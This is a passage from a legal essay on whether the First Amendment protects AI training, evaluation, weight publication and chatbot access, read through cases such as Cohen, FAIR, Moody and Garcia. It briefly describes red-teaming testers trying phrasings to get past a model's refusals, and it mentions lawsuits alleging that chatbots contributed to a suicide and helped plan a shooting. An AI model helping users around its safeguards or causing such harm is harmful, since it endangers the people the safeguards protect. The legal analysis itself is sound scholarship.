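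Blackmun's best precedent was *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Jerry Falwell, a well-known minister, sued the magazine for intentional infliction of emotional distress after it published a crude parody of him. That tort applies to anyone who deliberately or recklessly causes severe distress by outrageous behavior, so it is as general as promissory estoppel. The Supreme Court nevertheless held unanimously that a public figure could not recover under it for a publication without proving a false statement of fact, made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Blackmun saw no meaningful difference between compensating a person for distress and compensating him for a lost job. He would have required an interest of the highest order, and he thought Minnesota's interest in enforcing the promise fell well short of that.

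Justice David Souter wrote a separate dissent, which Blackmun, Justice Thurgood Marshall and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined. He argued that general laws can restrict speech as effectively as laws aimed at speech, so a court should weigh the interests in each case. Here he gave great weight to the voters' interest in knowing who the source was, because the leak reflected on Cohen's character, and perhaps on that of the candidate he was advising, and such information might decide an election. Souter accepted that newspapers might have to pay for breaking a promise to a private person whose identity mattered less to the public.

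O'Connor joined the majority in *Arcara* but dissented in *Cohen*. She evidently saw closing a building over prostitution as a different problem from making a newspaper pay damages for printing a name, even though the law was general in both cases.

### Whether the newspapers assumed the duty themselves

Blackmun was right that speech triggered the papers' liability. A newspaper can break a promise of confidentiality only by communicating something, and if the two papers had left out Cohen's name, he would have had no case. Printing a political story is plainly expressive, so the case seems to fall within *Arcara*'s exception for expressive conduct. White did not mention *Arcara* and relied on the generality of the law, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the tort in *Hustler* was also general.

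His more persuasive answer was that the newspapers had chosen the restriction. In *Daily Mail*, the state itself had barred newspapers from printing the names of young people accused of crimes. Minnesota law only required people to keep certain promises, whatever their subject. The parties had decided what would stay secret, so any limit on publishing the truth was "self-imposed", and the newspapers had received the documents in return for their promise. This explains why a court can enforce an ordinary nondisclosure agreement while recognizing that disclosure is speech.

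Souter objected that the newspapers had not met the legal requirements for waiving a constitutional right, and that they could not waive the public's interest in the information anyway. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because without a promise Cohen would have kept the records and voters would have learned nothing from him. If courts refused to enforce promises whenever the source turned out to be newsworthy, the most important sources would have less reason than others to trust reporters.

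White's opinion still contains some tension. To show that the state was involved, he described promissory estoppel as creating obligations "never explicitly assumed by the parties", but a few pages later he called the restrictions self-imposed. The statements can be reconciled, since the reporters explicitly promised secrecy but did not explicitly agree to pay damages if their papers broke the promise. Even so, part of the obligation, the duty to pay damages, came from the state.

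The enacted AI laws make the safety framework mandatory, so the state would supply much more of the obligation than it did in *Cohen*. *Cohen* therefore supports enforcing a security promise that a developer makes freely, such as one in a customer contract, better than it supports enforcing a framework. But a developer can break a security promise without publishing anything, so the state would not have to overcome Blackmun's main objection.

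The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for the Minnesota Supreme Court to decide whether Cohen had met the requirements of promissory estoppel and whether the state constitution gave the press more protection. In 1992 the Minnesota court reinstated his $200,000 award. Unlike Cloud Books, which had won under its state constitution after losing in the U.S. Supreme Court, the newspapers lost again in state court.

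### Food Lion and damages for publication

*Cohen* left open what happens when a news organization breaks a general law while gathering a story, but the story causes most of the harm. The Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals faced this question in *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999). Two ABC reporters had used false résumés to get jobs at Food Lion supermarkets in North and South Carolina. They secretly filmed how employees handled food, and ABC broadcast some of the footage in a report accusing the chain of selling spoiled meat.

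Food Lion sued ABC over its reporters' methods, alleging fraud, trespass and breach of the duty of loyalty that employees owe their employer. It did not sue for libel, which would have required it to prove that ABC had knowingly or recklessly broadcast falsehoods. A jury awarded Food Lion $1,402 in compensation and more than $5.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $315,000. The appeals court rejected the fraud claim, which eliminated the punitive damages. It upheld the findings of trespass and disloyalty, for which the jury had awarded one dollar each.

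On those two claims the court followed *Cohen*. The duties applied to everyone, and ABC could gather news without breaking them, so the First Amendment did not protect the reporters. But Food Lion also wanted compensation for the sales and goodwill it had lost after the broadcast. The court followed *Hustler* and refused, because Food Lion could not get the kind of damages libel law provides unless it met the First Amendment requirements for libel.

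The distinction between Cohen and Food Lion is not perfectly clear, since Cohen also lost his job because of what the newspapers published. The Fourth Circuit relied on Justice White's distinction between economic loss from a broken promise and injury to reputation, but a company that loses customers after a damaging broadcast also suffers economic loss. A firmer distinction is that the newspapers had promised not to publish Cohen's name, while ABC had made Food Lion no promise about what it would broadcast. The reporters had already trespassed and breached their duty of loyalty before the program aired, so a court could hold them liable for both without considering what the program said.

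## How courts decide whether conduct is inherently expressive

*Arcara*'s first exception, for expressive conduct, plainly did not cover prostitution, but a lot of conduct is harder to classify. Courts decide whether such conduct is expressive using a test from two cases about flags.

### A taped flag in Seattle and a burned one in Dallas

On May 10, 1970, a college student named Spence hung his own American flag upside down from his apartment window in Seattle, with a peace symbol made of black tape on each side. He was protesting the invasion of Cambodia and the killings at Kent State University, which had both happened a few days earlier. Three police officers saw the flag, seized it and arrested him. A jury convicted him under a state law against attaching any design to the flag, and he received a suspended ten-day sentence and a $75 fine.

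In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It treated the display as expression because Spence intended to convey a "particularized message" and the people who saw the flag were very likely to understand it. *A Gricean Theory of Expressive Conduct* (2023) explains that these two reasons became the two parts of the Spence test.

The second part depends heavily on context. The Supreme Court thought that the same flag might look merely bizarre in 1974, but that few people could have missed its point in May 1970. The size of the audience did not matter, and there was no evidence that anyone except the three officers had noticed the flag.

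Gregory Lee Johnson burned an American flag outside the 1984 Republican National Convention in Dallas to protest Ronald Reagan's policies, according to the U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary*. Texas prosecuted him for desecrating the flag, and in 1989 the Supreme Court ruled in his favor. The Court again relied heavily on context, as the excerpts in Teaching American History's *Texas v. Johnson* show. It found the political nature of the act "overwhelmingly apparent" because Johnson burned the flag at the climax of a political demonstration.

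Washington conceded that its defendant was communicating, and so did Texas at oral argument. Even Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in *Spence*, agreed that the display was a form of communication. The Supreme Court therefore developed its test in cases that hardly needed one, which may be why the test gives so little guidance in close cases.

### The Boston parade

In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court relaxed the requirement that expressive conduct convey a particular message. A veterans' council that ran Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade had refused to let a gay, lesbian and bisexual group march as a unit, and the Massachusetts courts, applying a state antidiscrimination law, had ordered the council to include the group. The Supreme Court sided with the council. The Free Speech Center's *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian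 and Bisexual Group of Boston (1995)* treats the case as establishing that private groups may define their own expression.

The council had admitted groups with all sorts of messages, so the parade as a whole had no single message. The Court held that First Amendment protection did not require one. If the Amendment protected only narrow, easily stated messages, it would not cover Jackson Pollock's paintings, Arnold Schoenberg's music or Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky".

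*Hurley* helps a speaker whose message is vague or mixed, but it may not help much when the activity is not a familiar kind of expression. People can recognize a Pollock as a painting without being able to say what it means, but they may watch an employer turn away a job recruiter and not suspect that the employer is expressing anything.

### Military recruiters at law schools

The Supreme Court's *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc.* (2006), usually called *FAIR*, involved that kind of conduct. Many law schools refused to help employers that discriminated based on sexual orientation. The military at the time generally excluded people who said they were gay, so the schools restricted its recruiters. Congress responded with the Solomon Amendment, under which a whole university loses certain federal funds if any part of it gives military recruiters worse access than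 other employers get. Some schools had tried to satisfy an earlier version of the law by having military recruiters interview students on the undergraduate campus, which the amended version ruled out.

An association of law schools and faculties sued. All eight participating justices ruled for the government, in an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts. Congress may attach a condition to funding if it could impose the same requirement directly, so Roberts asked whether it could order the schools to admit the recruiters.

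The schools argued that treating the military differently expressed their disapproval of its policy. Roberts replied that the First Amendment protects conduct only if it is "inherently expressive". A person who saw a recruiter interviewing students away from the law school could not tell whether the school objected to the military, the school had run out of rooms, or the recruiter preferred to interview elsewhere. The message came from the schools' explanation of their conduct, and Roberts called the need for that explanation "strong evidence" that the conduct was not inherently expressive.

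He worried that people could turn any conduct into speech by talking about it. If a man announced that he was refusing to pay income tax to protest the Internal Revenue Service, a court would then have to apply the O'Brien test to the tax code. A frontier developer that left out a legally required off switch and published an essay explaining why would be in much the same position as the tax resister.

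### *FAIR* on compelled speech, association and O'Brien

The law schools also claimed that the Solomon Amendment compelled them to speak, because a school that sent emails or posted notices for other employers had to do the same for the military. The Supreme Court agreed that even a factual notice of an interview's time and room is compelled speech, subject to First Amendment scrutiny. But it considered this speech "plainly incidental" to a rule about conduct. Roberts compared the amendment to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which forces an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign.

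This part of *FAIR* is less useful to states defending AI laws than it first appears. The Solomon Amendment did not dictate what the emails said, and a school had to send them for military recruiters only if it sent them for other recruiters. The enacted AI laws require a developer to publish a safety framework, whatever else it publishes.

Hosting recruiters also did not force the schools to carry someone else's message in their own speech. A school is not speaking when it arranges job interviews, whereas adding a group to a parade changes what the parade expresses. Roberts thought law students could distinguish between speech a school endorses and speech it permits because the law requires it.

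The schools based their association claim on *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000), in which the Court held that New Jersey could not make the Scouts accept a gay scoutmaster. The claim failed because recruiters visit a school to hire people and do not become members of it. Students and faculty remained free to organize against the military's policy.

Finally, Roberts held that the law would survive even if excluding recruiters were expressive. The appeals court had faulted the government for not proving that it needed equal access, since the military could advertise on television or offer to repay student loans. Roberts considered those alternatives irrelevant because, under the O'Brien test, it was enough that recruiting would be less effective without the law.

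### The boycott of Israel

In 2017, Arkansas began requiring companies that wanted state contracts to certify that they would not boycott Israel. The law, Act 710, exempted contracts worth less than $1,000 and companies that charged at least 20 percent less than the cheapest certified bidder. The *Arkansas Times*, a newspaper that did business with a public technical college, sued. It lost in the trial court but won before a divided appeals panel. The full appeals court then reheard the case and ruled for the state, with one of its ten judges dissenting.

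In *Arkansas Times LP v. Mark Waldrip* (2022), the Eighth Circuit first interpreted Act 710 narrowly. The law defined a boycott as refusing to deal, ending business activities, or taking "other actions" intended to limit commercial relations with Israel. Judge Jonathan Kobes read "other actions" to cover only commercial decisions, so the newspaper could still criticize Israel or the law itself. Applying *FAIR*, he concluded that these decisions are not inherently expressive because observers cannot tell why a company buys from one supplier instead of another unless the company explains it. He treated signing the certificate as speech, but only incidental to the regulation of those purchases.

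The newspaper's main precedent was *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants. Kobes read that case as protecting the speeches, marches and picketing around the boycott, but not the refusal to buy. But the Supreme Court did not let the merchants recover business losses caused by nonviolent protest. That is hard to explain if the refusal to buy had no protection, because the refusal caused those losses.

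Judge Jane Kelly's dissent was mostly about what Act 710 meant. She thought "other actions" could include posting signs or urging others to join a boycott. She also noted that the state could use a company's own statements as evidence that it was boycotting Israel. A company's explanation of a purchasing decision could therefore help prove that it had broken its promise, even though the explanation could not make the decision expressive. The state's best reply is that a racist sign can likewise prove illegal hiring without turning hiring into speech.

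Legal scholars disagree about the decision. *Preserving the Right to Boycott* (2023) argues that it undercuts a historically important form of American political expression. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who had joined a brief supporting Arkansas, called it "basically correct" in *"Anti-BDS" Statute Imposing No-Boycott-Israel Term in Arkansas Government Contracts Is Constitutional*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, according to *Deeply Embedded* (Bernstein, 2024), which counts dozens of states with similar laws. That refusal set no precedent, so the Court has not settled the question.

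### Ballot applications in Tennessee

Tennessee makes it a felony for anyone except election officials to give another person the state's application form for an absentee ballot, even though the form is available online. Several civil rights and labor groups wanted to hand it out while encouraging eligible people to vote by mail. The trial court dismissed their lawsuit. It accepted that they meant to convey a message but held that someone who saw them only hand over a form would not understand the message.

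The Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal two to one in *Lichtenstein v. Hargett* (2023), but Judge Eric Murphy was less certain than the trial court that the conduct was not expressive. He saw a tension between *FAIR*, under which judges must disregard speech that accompanies conduct, and *Johnson*, under which they must consider context. Context often consists of speech, such as the slogans at Johnson's demonstration. Without context, even burning a flag is ambiguous, since federal law recommends burning as a dignified way to dispose of a worn one.

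Murphy suggested that *FAIR* might exclude only words that literally explain the act, such as "I am handing you this form to express that you should vote absentee." General talk about the benefits of voting by mail would then count as context. On a broader reading of *FAIR*, a court would have to ignore everything the groups said at their events. The narrower reading fits *Spence* and *Johnson* better, but it makes the result depend on fine differences in wording. Murphy did not choose between the two readings because he thought the ban would pass the *O'Brien* test anyway.

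He considered that test much closer to rational-basis review than to ordinary intermediate scrutiny. Tennessee wanted to keep voters from wrongly thinking that they could vote by mail, or that they had to fill out the form to vote at all. It did not have to prove that such mistakes were common or explain why a ban on unsolicited forms would not be enough. If other courts agree, a developer may gain little by persuading a judge that its conduct is expressive, so long as the state's reason for the law is unrelated to the message. California, New York and Illinois are outside the Sixth Circuit, so its view does not bind federal courts there.

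Judge Helene White dissented. She thought handing someone the form with even a little context conveys support for voting by mail, and she objected that the Supreme Court has never told judges to use rational-basis review for expressive conduct. In her main argument, which did not depend on the Spence test, she compared the groups to people who circulate petitions or distribute pamphlets, activities that necessarily involve political speech. She would have required much stronger reasons for the ban.

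### Filming and other ways of producing speech

The main criticism of the inherently expressive test is that courts applying it look for a message in the act itself, while many acts matter to free speech because of what they produce. For example, a woman who silently films an arrest from her window conveys no message to anyone on the street. Under the Spence test her filming seems to be unprotected conduct, although the First Amendment would protect the video if she posted it.

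A federal trial judge in Philadelphia reached roughly that result in 2016. Police had stopped a student who photographed officers outside a house party and a legal observer who tried to film an arrest at a protest. The judge ruled against both because they had not been trying to express anything at the time. In *Fields v. City of Philadelphia* (2017), the Third Circuit rejected this reasoning and held that the First Amendment protects making photographs and recordings, because protecting only the finished material would be meaningless.

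The Seventh Circuit took a similar approach in *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), which concerned an Illinois law against recording conversations without everyone's consent. Illinois argued that this was a general law with only an incidental effect on speech. The court disagreed because the penalty was triggered by using a recording device, a tool of communication.

These courts treated the Spence test as the wrong test for filming because filming creates speech. The Sixth Circuit left room for a similar argument in *Lichtenstein*, where Murphy wrote that a law can target speech by restricting its "inputs", such as ink or money. His main example was *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down Colorado's ban on paying people to circulate petitions. Paying a worker expresses nothing, but the ban inevitably reduced the amount of political speech. In Murphy's view, Tennessee's ban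 did not, because the groups could say just as much about absentee voting without the form. The ban might make them less effective, but a speed limit might do the same by slowing their travel between events.

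## Whether training, evaluating or releasing an AI model is expressive

The filming cases give a frontier developer two possible arguments. It can claim that its work on a model is itself expressive, or it can concede that the work is not expressive but claim protection because it produces speech. The strength of either argument depends on whether the developer was training, evaluating or releasing the model when the law intervened, because each act has a different audience, or none.

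### Training

A developer first chooses the training data, a very large collection of text, images and computer code. An algorithm then repeatedly has the model predict pieces of that data, measures the errors, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce them. Finally, people shape the model's behavior by writing sample answers, rating its responses, and deciding what it should refuse to do.

A visitor to the data center during the middle stage would see racks of chips and couldn't tell from them what the developer wanted to say, or whether the model would write essays or predict protein shapes. The developer could publish a list of the values it hoped to instill, but *FAIR* treats the need for such an explanation as evidence that the conduct is not inherently expressive. The computation fails that test about as clearly as the law schools' treatment of recruiters did.

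The first and last stages are harder, because people are making choices about content. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) calls these choices editorial. Developers influence which assumptions a model absorbs when they pick its data, and they decide what it will not write when they set its guardrails. His best example is Google's Gemini, which briefly produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. People blamed Google, he argues, because they understood that the images reflected opinions Google controlled, and Google soon made different choices.

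*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) focuses on the training data. Copyright law protects a compilation for its selection and arrangement, even if nobody could copyright the items in it. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give starkly different answers from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis reasons that if the texts and their selection are both speech, the resulting model deserves no less protection than its parts. He would apply strict scrutiny to laws that target the size, development or dissemination of large language models, which are trained on text. He doesn't extend the argument to models of protein folding or the game of Go.

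Law professors Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) take the opposite view in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argue that a developer builds a frontier model to be able to say nearly anything, not to say something in particular. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing, and it can name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at the company disagrees. Salib's longer article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, compares developers to parents, who shape how a child talks but do not speak the child's words.

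The Gemini episode supports a narrower point than Barthold needs. It shows that a developer can express a view by adjusting a particular behavior, but not that the developer has a view about corn rootworms. Salib and his two co-authors accept that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. The two sides are therefore closer on deliberate shaping than on the rest of training. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, took a position roughly between them at a September 2026 panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). She said that some of what developers do to create a chatbot is expressive but a lot of it is not, and that it is hard to tell which is which.

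Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, partly accept the editorial theory. They think that a company's choices about data and feedback may make outputs indirectly its speech. But they worry that this reasoning would protect too much, since companies also influence their speech by hiring and firing people, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect every such decision. *Associated Press v. NLRB* supports their concern. Choosing an editor affects the news more directly than choosing a training schedule affects a chatbot's opinions, yet the Supreme Court let labor law limit AP's choice, in part because AP kept control of its copy. By analogy, a training rule that did not change the developer's data or values would be easier to defend than one that did.

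A pending lawsuit concerns a rule of the second kind. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado over a law requiring developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports xAI's claim that developing a model is an "expressive act". Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that, according to xAI, the company would have to retrain or constrain Grok to comply, for instance by adding guardrails or changing the weight it gives to different training data. The U.S. Justice Department moved to join the suit, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* says the department's claims rest on equal protection, not free speech.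 xAI's argument gets stronger the more the Colorado law dictates what Grok tells people, whereas a duty to encrypt a model's weights would require none of the changes xAI complains about.

### Evaluating

To evaluate a model, testers write prompts, run them, and score the responses. To find dangerous capabilities, they may ask the model to help design a pathogen or break into a network, and may try many phrasings to get around its refusals. This adversarial testing is called red teaming.

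Evaluation has the weakest claim to be expressive conduct. Testers write prompts to find out how a model will respond, not to communicate with anyone. The only people who see the exchange work for the developer or its contractors. An outsider who watched a technician ask a model for nerve gas recipes might well misunderstand the technician's purpose.

The developer could instead cite the filming cases, since evaluation also creates information that someone may later publish. That argument would help a university researcher whom the government had forbidden to probe a model. It helps a developer much less when the government orders the testing, because the developer can still run other tests and publish its own conclusions. If the developer must also report its scores, it can object to the reporting requirement as compelled speech, but that objection does not apply to the testing.

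Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, writing about an early version of SB 1047, imagine a California regulation under which experts try to make a model design a new bioweapon. If the experts succeed, the developer must block such requests or shelve the model. The professors admit that in 2024 no reliable method existed for preventing users from getting around safeguards, so the regulation might in practice have kept a model off the market. They still see no First Amendment violation, pointing out that a fire-prone state may ban outdoor burning in a dry year even if protesters then cannot burn effigies.

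The comparison to a burn ban works better for the testing than for the penalty. A burn ban applies to any fire, whatever the person who lit it wanted to say, but a model fails the hypothetical test because of what its answer contains, and that answer may be a page of text. The professors respond that the state cares about what the model enables people to do, not about any idea it expresses. That may well be the right reading of such a rule, but it is an argument about the rule's purpose, not just about whether testing is conduct.

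### Publishing the weights

A developer can release a model by publishing the weights, which lets anyone download, run and alter the model, or by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting users send prompts and receive responses.

Publishing a model's weights involves posting a file, as publishing a document can, but people do not read weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), an article about possible export controls, describes them as billions of numbers whose main use is to tell a computer what to do. It contrasts them with source code, which programmers also use to explain ideas to each other, and which some courts have treated as speech for that reason.

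Developers might respond that the weights at least convey information about the model. Rozenshtein answers with an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but this does not make padlocks speech. Everything conveys information about itself, so if that were enough, the First Amendment would cover every object and every act.

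Rozenshtein and his two co-authors add that no human writes the weights, and that leading experts needed months and a lot of computing power to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. Paradis replies that nearly all electronic speech is unintelligible in its raw form. Nobody can read the marks on a compact disc or the pulses in an optical fiber, and a digital photograph is just numbers until software decodes it. After *Hurley*, speech also doesn't need a clear meaning to be protected.

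Paradis is right that unreadable numbers can carry speech. But a compact disc always plays the song its publisher wanted people to hear, whereas a set of weights holds no particular text. Its output depends on the user's input, and the publisher has not seen most of that output. This lack of definite content is a better reason to deny coverage than unreadability, although *Hurley* complicates it. The professors quote *Spence*'s requirement of a "particularized message", which the Court relaxed in *Hurley* for the Boston parade. They need to add that a file of numbers, unlike a parade, is not a familiar form of expression.

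In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model but not its weights. Engineers write those algorithms in readable languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. Mark and Scher work at two AI safety organizations and favor restricting the release of dangerous models.

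They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architectural design may express something while its elevator shafts and fire exits serve a function. They acknowledge that a language model's function is to produce expression, so its two sides are harder to separate than a building's. Distinguishing expression from function also protects developers less than it may seem to, because writing or publishing an algorithm communicates it to other people, but running it on a cluster of chips does not. Similarly, an architect may publish plans for a tower that the fire code forbids anyone to build.

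Paradis draws almost the opposite line, applying strict scrutiny to laws on weights and giving most algorithms weaker protection. He regards an algorithm as a set of instructions, and courts have often reviewed restrictions on instructions under the O'Brien test. They disagree because Mark and Scher ask whether people use a model or algorithm to communicate with each other, while Paradis asks what went into it. The first question is closer to *Spence* and *FAIR*. Expressive inputs don't necessarily make a product expressive, since a recycling plant can make cardboard from newspapers. But a model, unlike cardboard, retains patterns from the text, and those patterns affect what it later produces.

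Even Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. The first protects users. Just as the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody can read the compiled program, a ban on distributing weights might violate the rights of people who want to run the model. He thinks this rarely matters, because most people use models hosted on companies' servers. The second exception covers a person who releases weights to protest AI regulation. Rozenshtein would apply the equivalent of the O'Brien test, so the government would still win if it met that test. After *FAIR*, the protester might not qualify even for that review, since a file on a server looks the same whether its owner is protesting or looking for customers.

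### Offering access

A user who reads a chatbot's answer understands it without anyone explaining the developer's conduct, so the difficulty under *FAIR* is deciding whose message it is. The answer may not express anything a human meant, and developers often warn users not to take a chatbot's statements as the company's views.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson consider the developer's own First Amendment claim a hard question. Models generate text that nobody at the company wrote, saw or expected, and one scholar has compared this text to patterns in clouds or the sound in a seashell. But developers design models to produce meaningful sentences and to favor some kinds over others. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson think a court may not have to resolve this question, because users' rights provide a stronger basis for protection.

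Users have a right to listen. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipient's rights, not the foreign sender's. Readers also have a right to read Aristotle, although he has no rights under the U.S. Constitution. Users have rights as speakers too, since many draft and edit their own writing with a model, much as photographers use a camera.

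Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reject the listening argument. They argue that a model intends nothing, so its outputs are not speech, and that people have at most a weak right to receive something that isn't speech. *Lamont* does not refute them, because human beings wrote the propaganda in that case and meant it. But their view has the unattractive consequence that a state could bar chatbots from discussing abortion and face little or no First Amendment review.

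Salib avoids this result. He agrees that outputs are nobody's protected speech, but he places listening and tools for speech in an outer zone where the First Amendment still applies, usually with intermediate scrutiny or weaker review. He therefore disagrees with Volokh and his co-authors mainly about how strong the protection is. Barthold argues for much stronger protection. He contends that most current proposals to regulate outputs are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny.

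A developer's argument against a safety duty that users never notice gets weaker the more it relies on those users' rights. At the September 2026 panel, Barthold said he had deliberately put the companies' own rights third, after the right to listen and the right to use tools for speech. For example, a chatbot user loses nothing when the developer protects the model's weights from theft. In his paper, Barthold grants that a state may regulate an AI company's "data practices, cybersecurity, energy usage, whatever", as long as it does not interfere with the model's words.

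Users lose something when a law delays or prevents a release. Barthold relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. Sellers would have stocked fewer books to be safe, and the public would have had fewer to read. But the closure order in *Arcara* would also have deprived readers of a bookstore, and the Court did not apply First Amendment review to it. The Los Angeles ordinance, by contrast, punished the possession of a book in a bookstore. A developer that invokes its users' rights still has to show that the AI law resembles the ordinance more than the closure order.

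### *Moody* and Justice Barrett's questions

*Moody* is the best recent precedent for treating training choices as expression. A majority of the Supreme Court described compiling other people's speech as expressive activity, even when a platform uses algorithms to do it on a huge scale. If Facebook expresses something by removing posts that support Nazi ideology, a developer can argue that it also expresses something by training its model not to write them. Barthold concedes that the Court did not strictly need this part of its opinion to decide the case, but the majority included it to guide the lower courts.

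The comparison fits guardrails better than training data. Facebook's users see the compilation of posts that Facebook has selected, but a chatbot's users never see the training data. They see new text that a model generates after learning from that data, and they usually cannot tell which sources the developer included.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about automation. She asked what would happen if a platform's algorithm simply showed each user whatever it predicted the user would like. She also imagined a company letting an AI system built on a large language model decide which posts are hateful. In that case, she asked, "has a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive choice"? She did not answer, but Paradis notes that she, like the rest of the majority, accepted that a company can use an algorithm to carry out its own expressive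 decisions.

Her questions suggest distinguishing between model behavior that the developer chose and behavior that it didn't. If a developer decides that its model must not praise terrorism and trains it accordingly, the model is carrying out the developer's choice when it refuses. But if the model says Paul is the best Beatle, that answer doesn't reflect a choice by a developer that never considered the question.

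Barthold considers any such test wrong and unworkable. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion in the library's books. The Boston parade organizers would have kept their First Amendment protection even if they had let everyone march. The test would also require judges to decide how much human choice is enough, when even editors cannot always explain why they ran a piece. Barthold proposes that any human choice, however far back in the process, should be enough, so courts would only need to ask whether the finished product is expressive.

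He is right that degrees of choice are hard to measure. But some human choice lies behind every manufactured product, so the outcome under his rule depends entirely on whether the finished product is expressive. That suits a law about what chatbots may say, but it is less useful against a law about how a company guards its servers, which does not regulate the finished product.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

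The first court to confront the question did so in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, comparing its chatbots to other media that courts had protected from similar claims.

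In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in central Florida, declined to treat a chatbot's words as speech. She thought the company had to show how chatbots resemble protected media, not just say that they do. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Relying on Justice Barrett's concurrence, she doubted that a human expressive choice lay behind the chatbot's words.

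Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reported. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, highlights that qualifier, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls the ruling a "punt". Some reports overstated the ruling. Courthouse News, for example, wrote that Conway had said large language models are not speech. Conway also let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", so the case does not support the view that model outputs lie entirely outside the First Amendment.

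Free-speech advocates objected anyway. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) said the ruling was wrong. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged prompt appellate review, which is not automatic at that stage, and argued that Conway was wrong to rely on Barrett. It is odd to draw a rule from questions that Barrett left open. But the company was asking for dismissal before anyone had gathered evidence about how its chatbots worked, and Conway could reasonably want to know more first.

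*Garcia* later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Her ruling does not bind other judges, and it concerned compensation for harm allegedly caused by a chatbot's words. A developer resisting a security or testing duty could easily distinguish the case, and so could a state that wanted to avoid arguing about whether a chatbot's words are speech.

The same defense is now before another federal court. A widow has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

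### The August 2026 ruling on personalized feeds

The most relevant recent ruling concerns social media. California's SB 976 generally bars platforms from showing minors personalized feeds without a parent's consent. TikTok, Meta and Google asked a federal court in San Jose to block three of the law's provisions, arguing that they burdened the speech of platforms and users. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused, holding that the companies had not shown, at this stage, that their feeds were expressive (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

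Davila reasoned that the companies rely on software to predict what will keep each user engaged, rather than deciding for themselves what is interesting. *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (Techdirt, 2026) quotes him calling this reliance "not an expressive judgment". *Google, TikTok, Meta lose bid to block California 'addictive feed' law* (Swift, 2026) reports that he compared the algorithms to a mirror. In effect, he answered Barrett's first question the way platforms had feared.

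Techdirt objects that the law now protects a platform when it blocks a post but not when it recommends one. The distinction is awkward, because moving one post up a feed moves the others down. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, adds that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content they enjoy. Later in August, Davila also declined to block the provisions while the companies appeal to the Ninth Circuit (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026).

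If the ruling survives, states will cite it in AI cases, since a language model also works by prediction. It would apply most naturally to a chatbot that its developer had trained only to keep people talking. As Barthold told the September panel, most developers also decide whether a model has a sense of humor and how firmly it should contradict a user who is wrong. It is harder to argue that those decisions merely reflect users' behavior.

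### Protection for conduct that expresses nothing

Even if a court decides that training expresses nothing, the First Amendment might still apply under the theory in Campbell's article. He uses the term "speech-facilitating conduct" for acts that express nothing but serve speech. These acts can come before the speech, like traveling to a protest, or after it, like collecting a speaker's fee.

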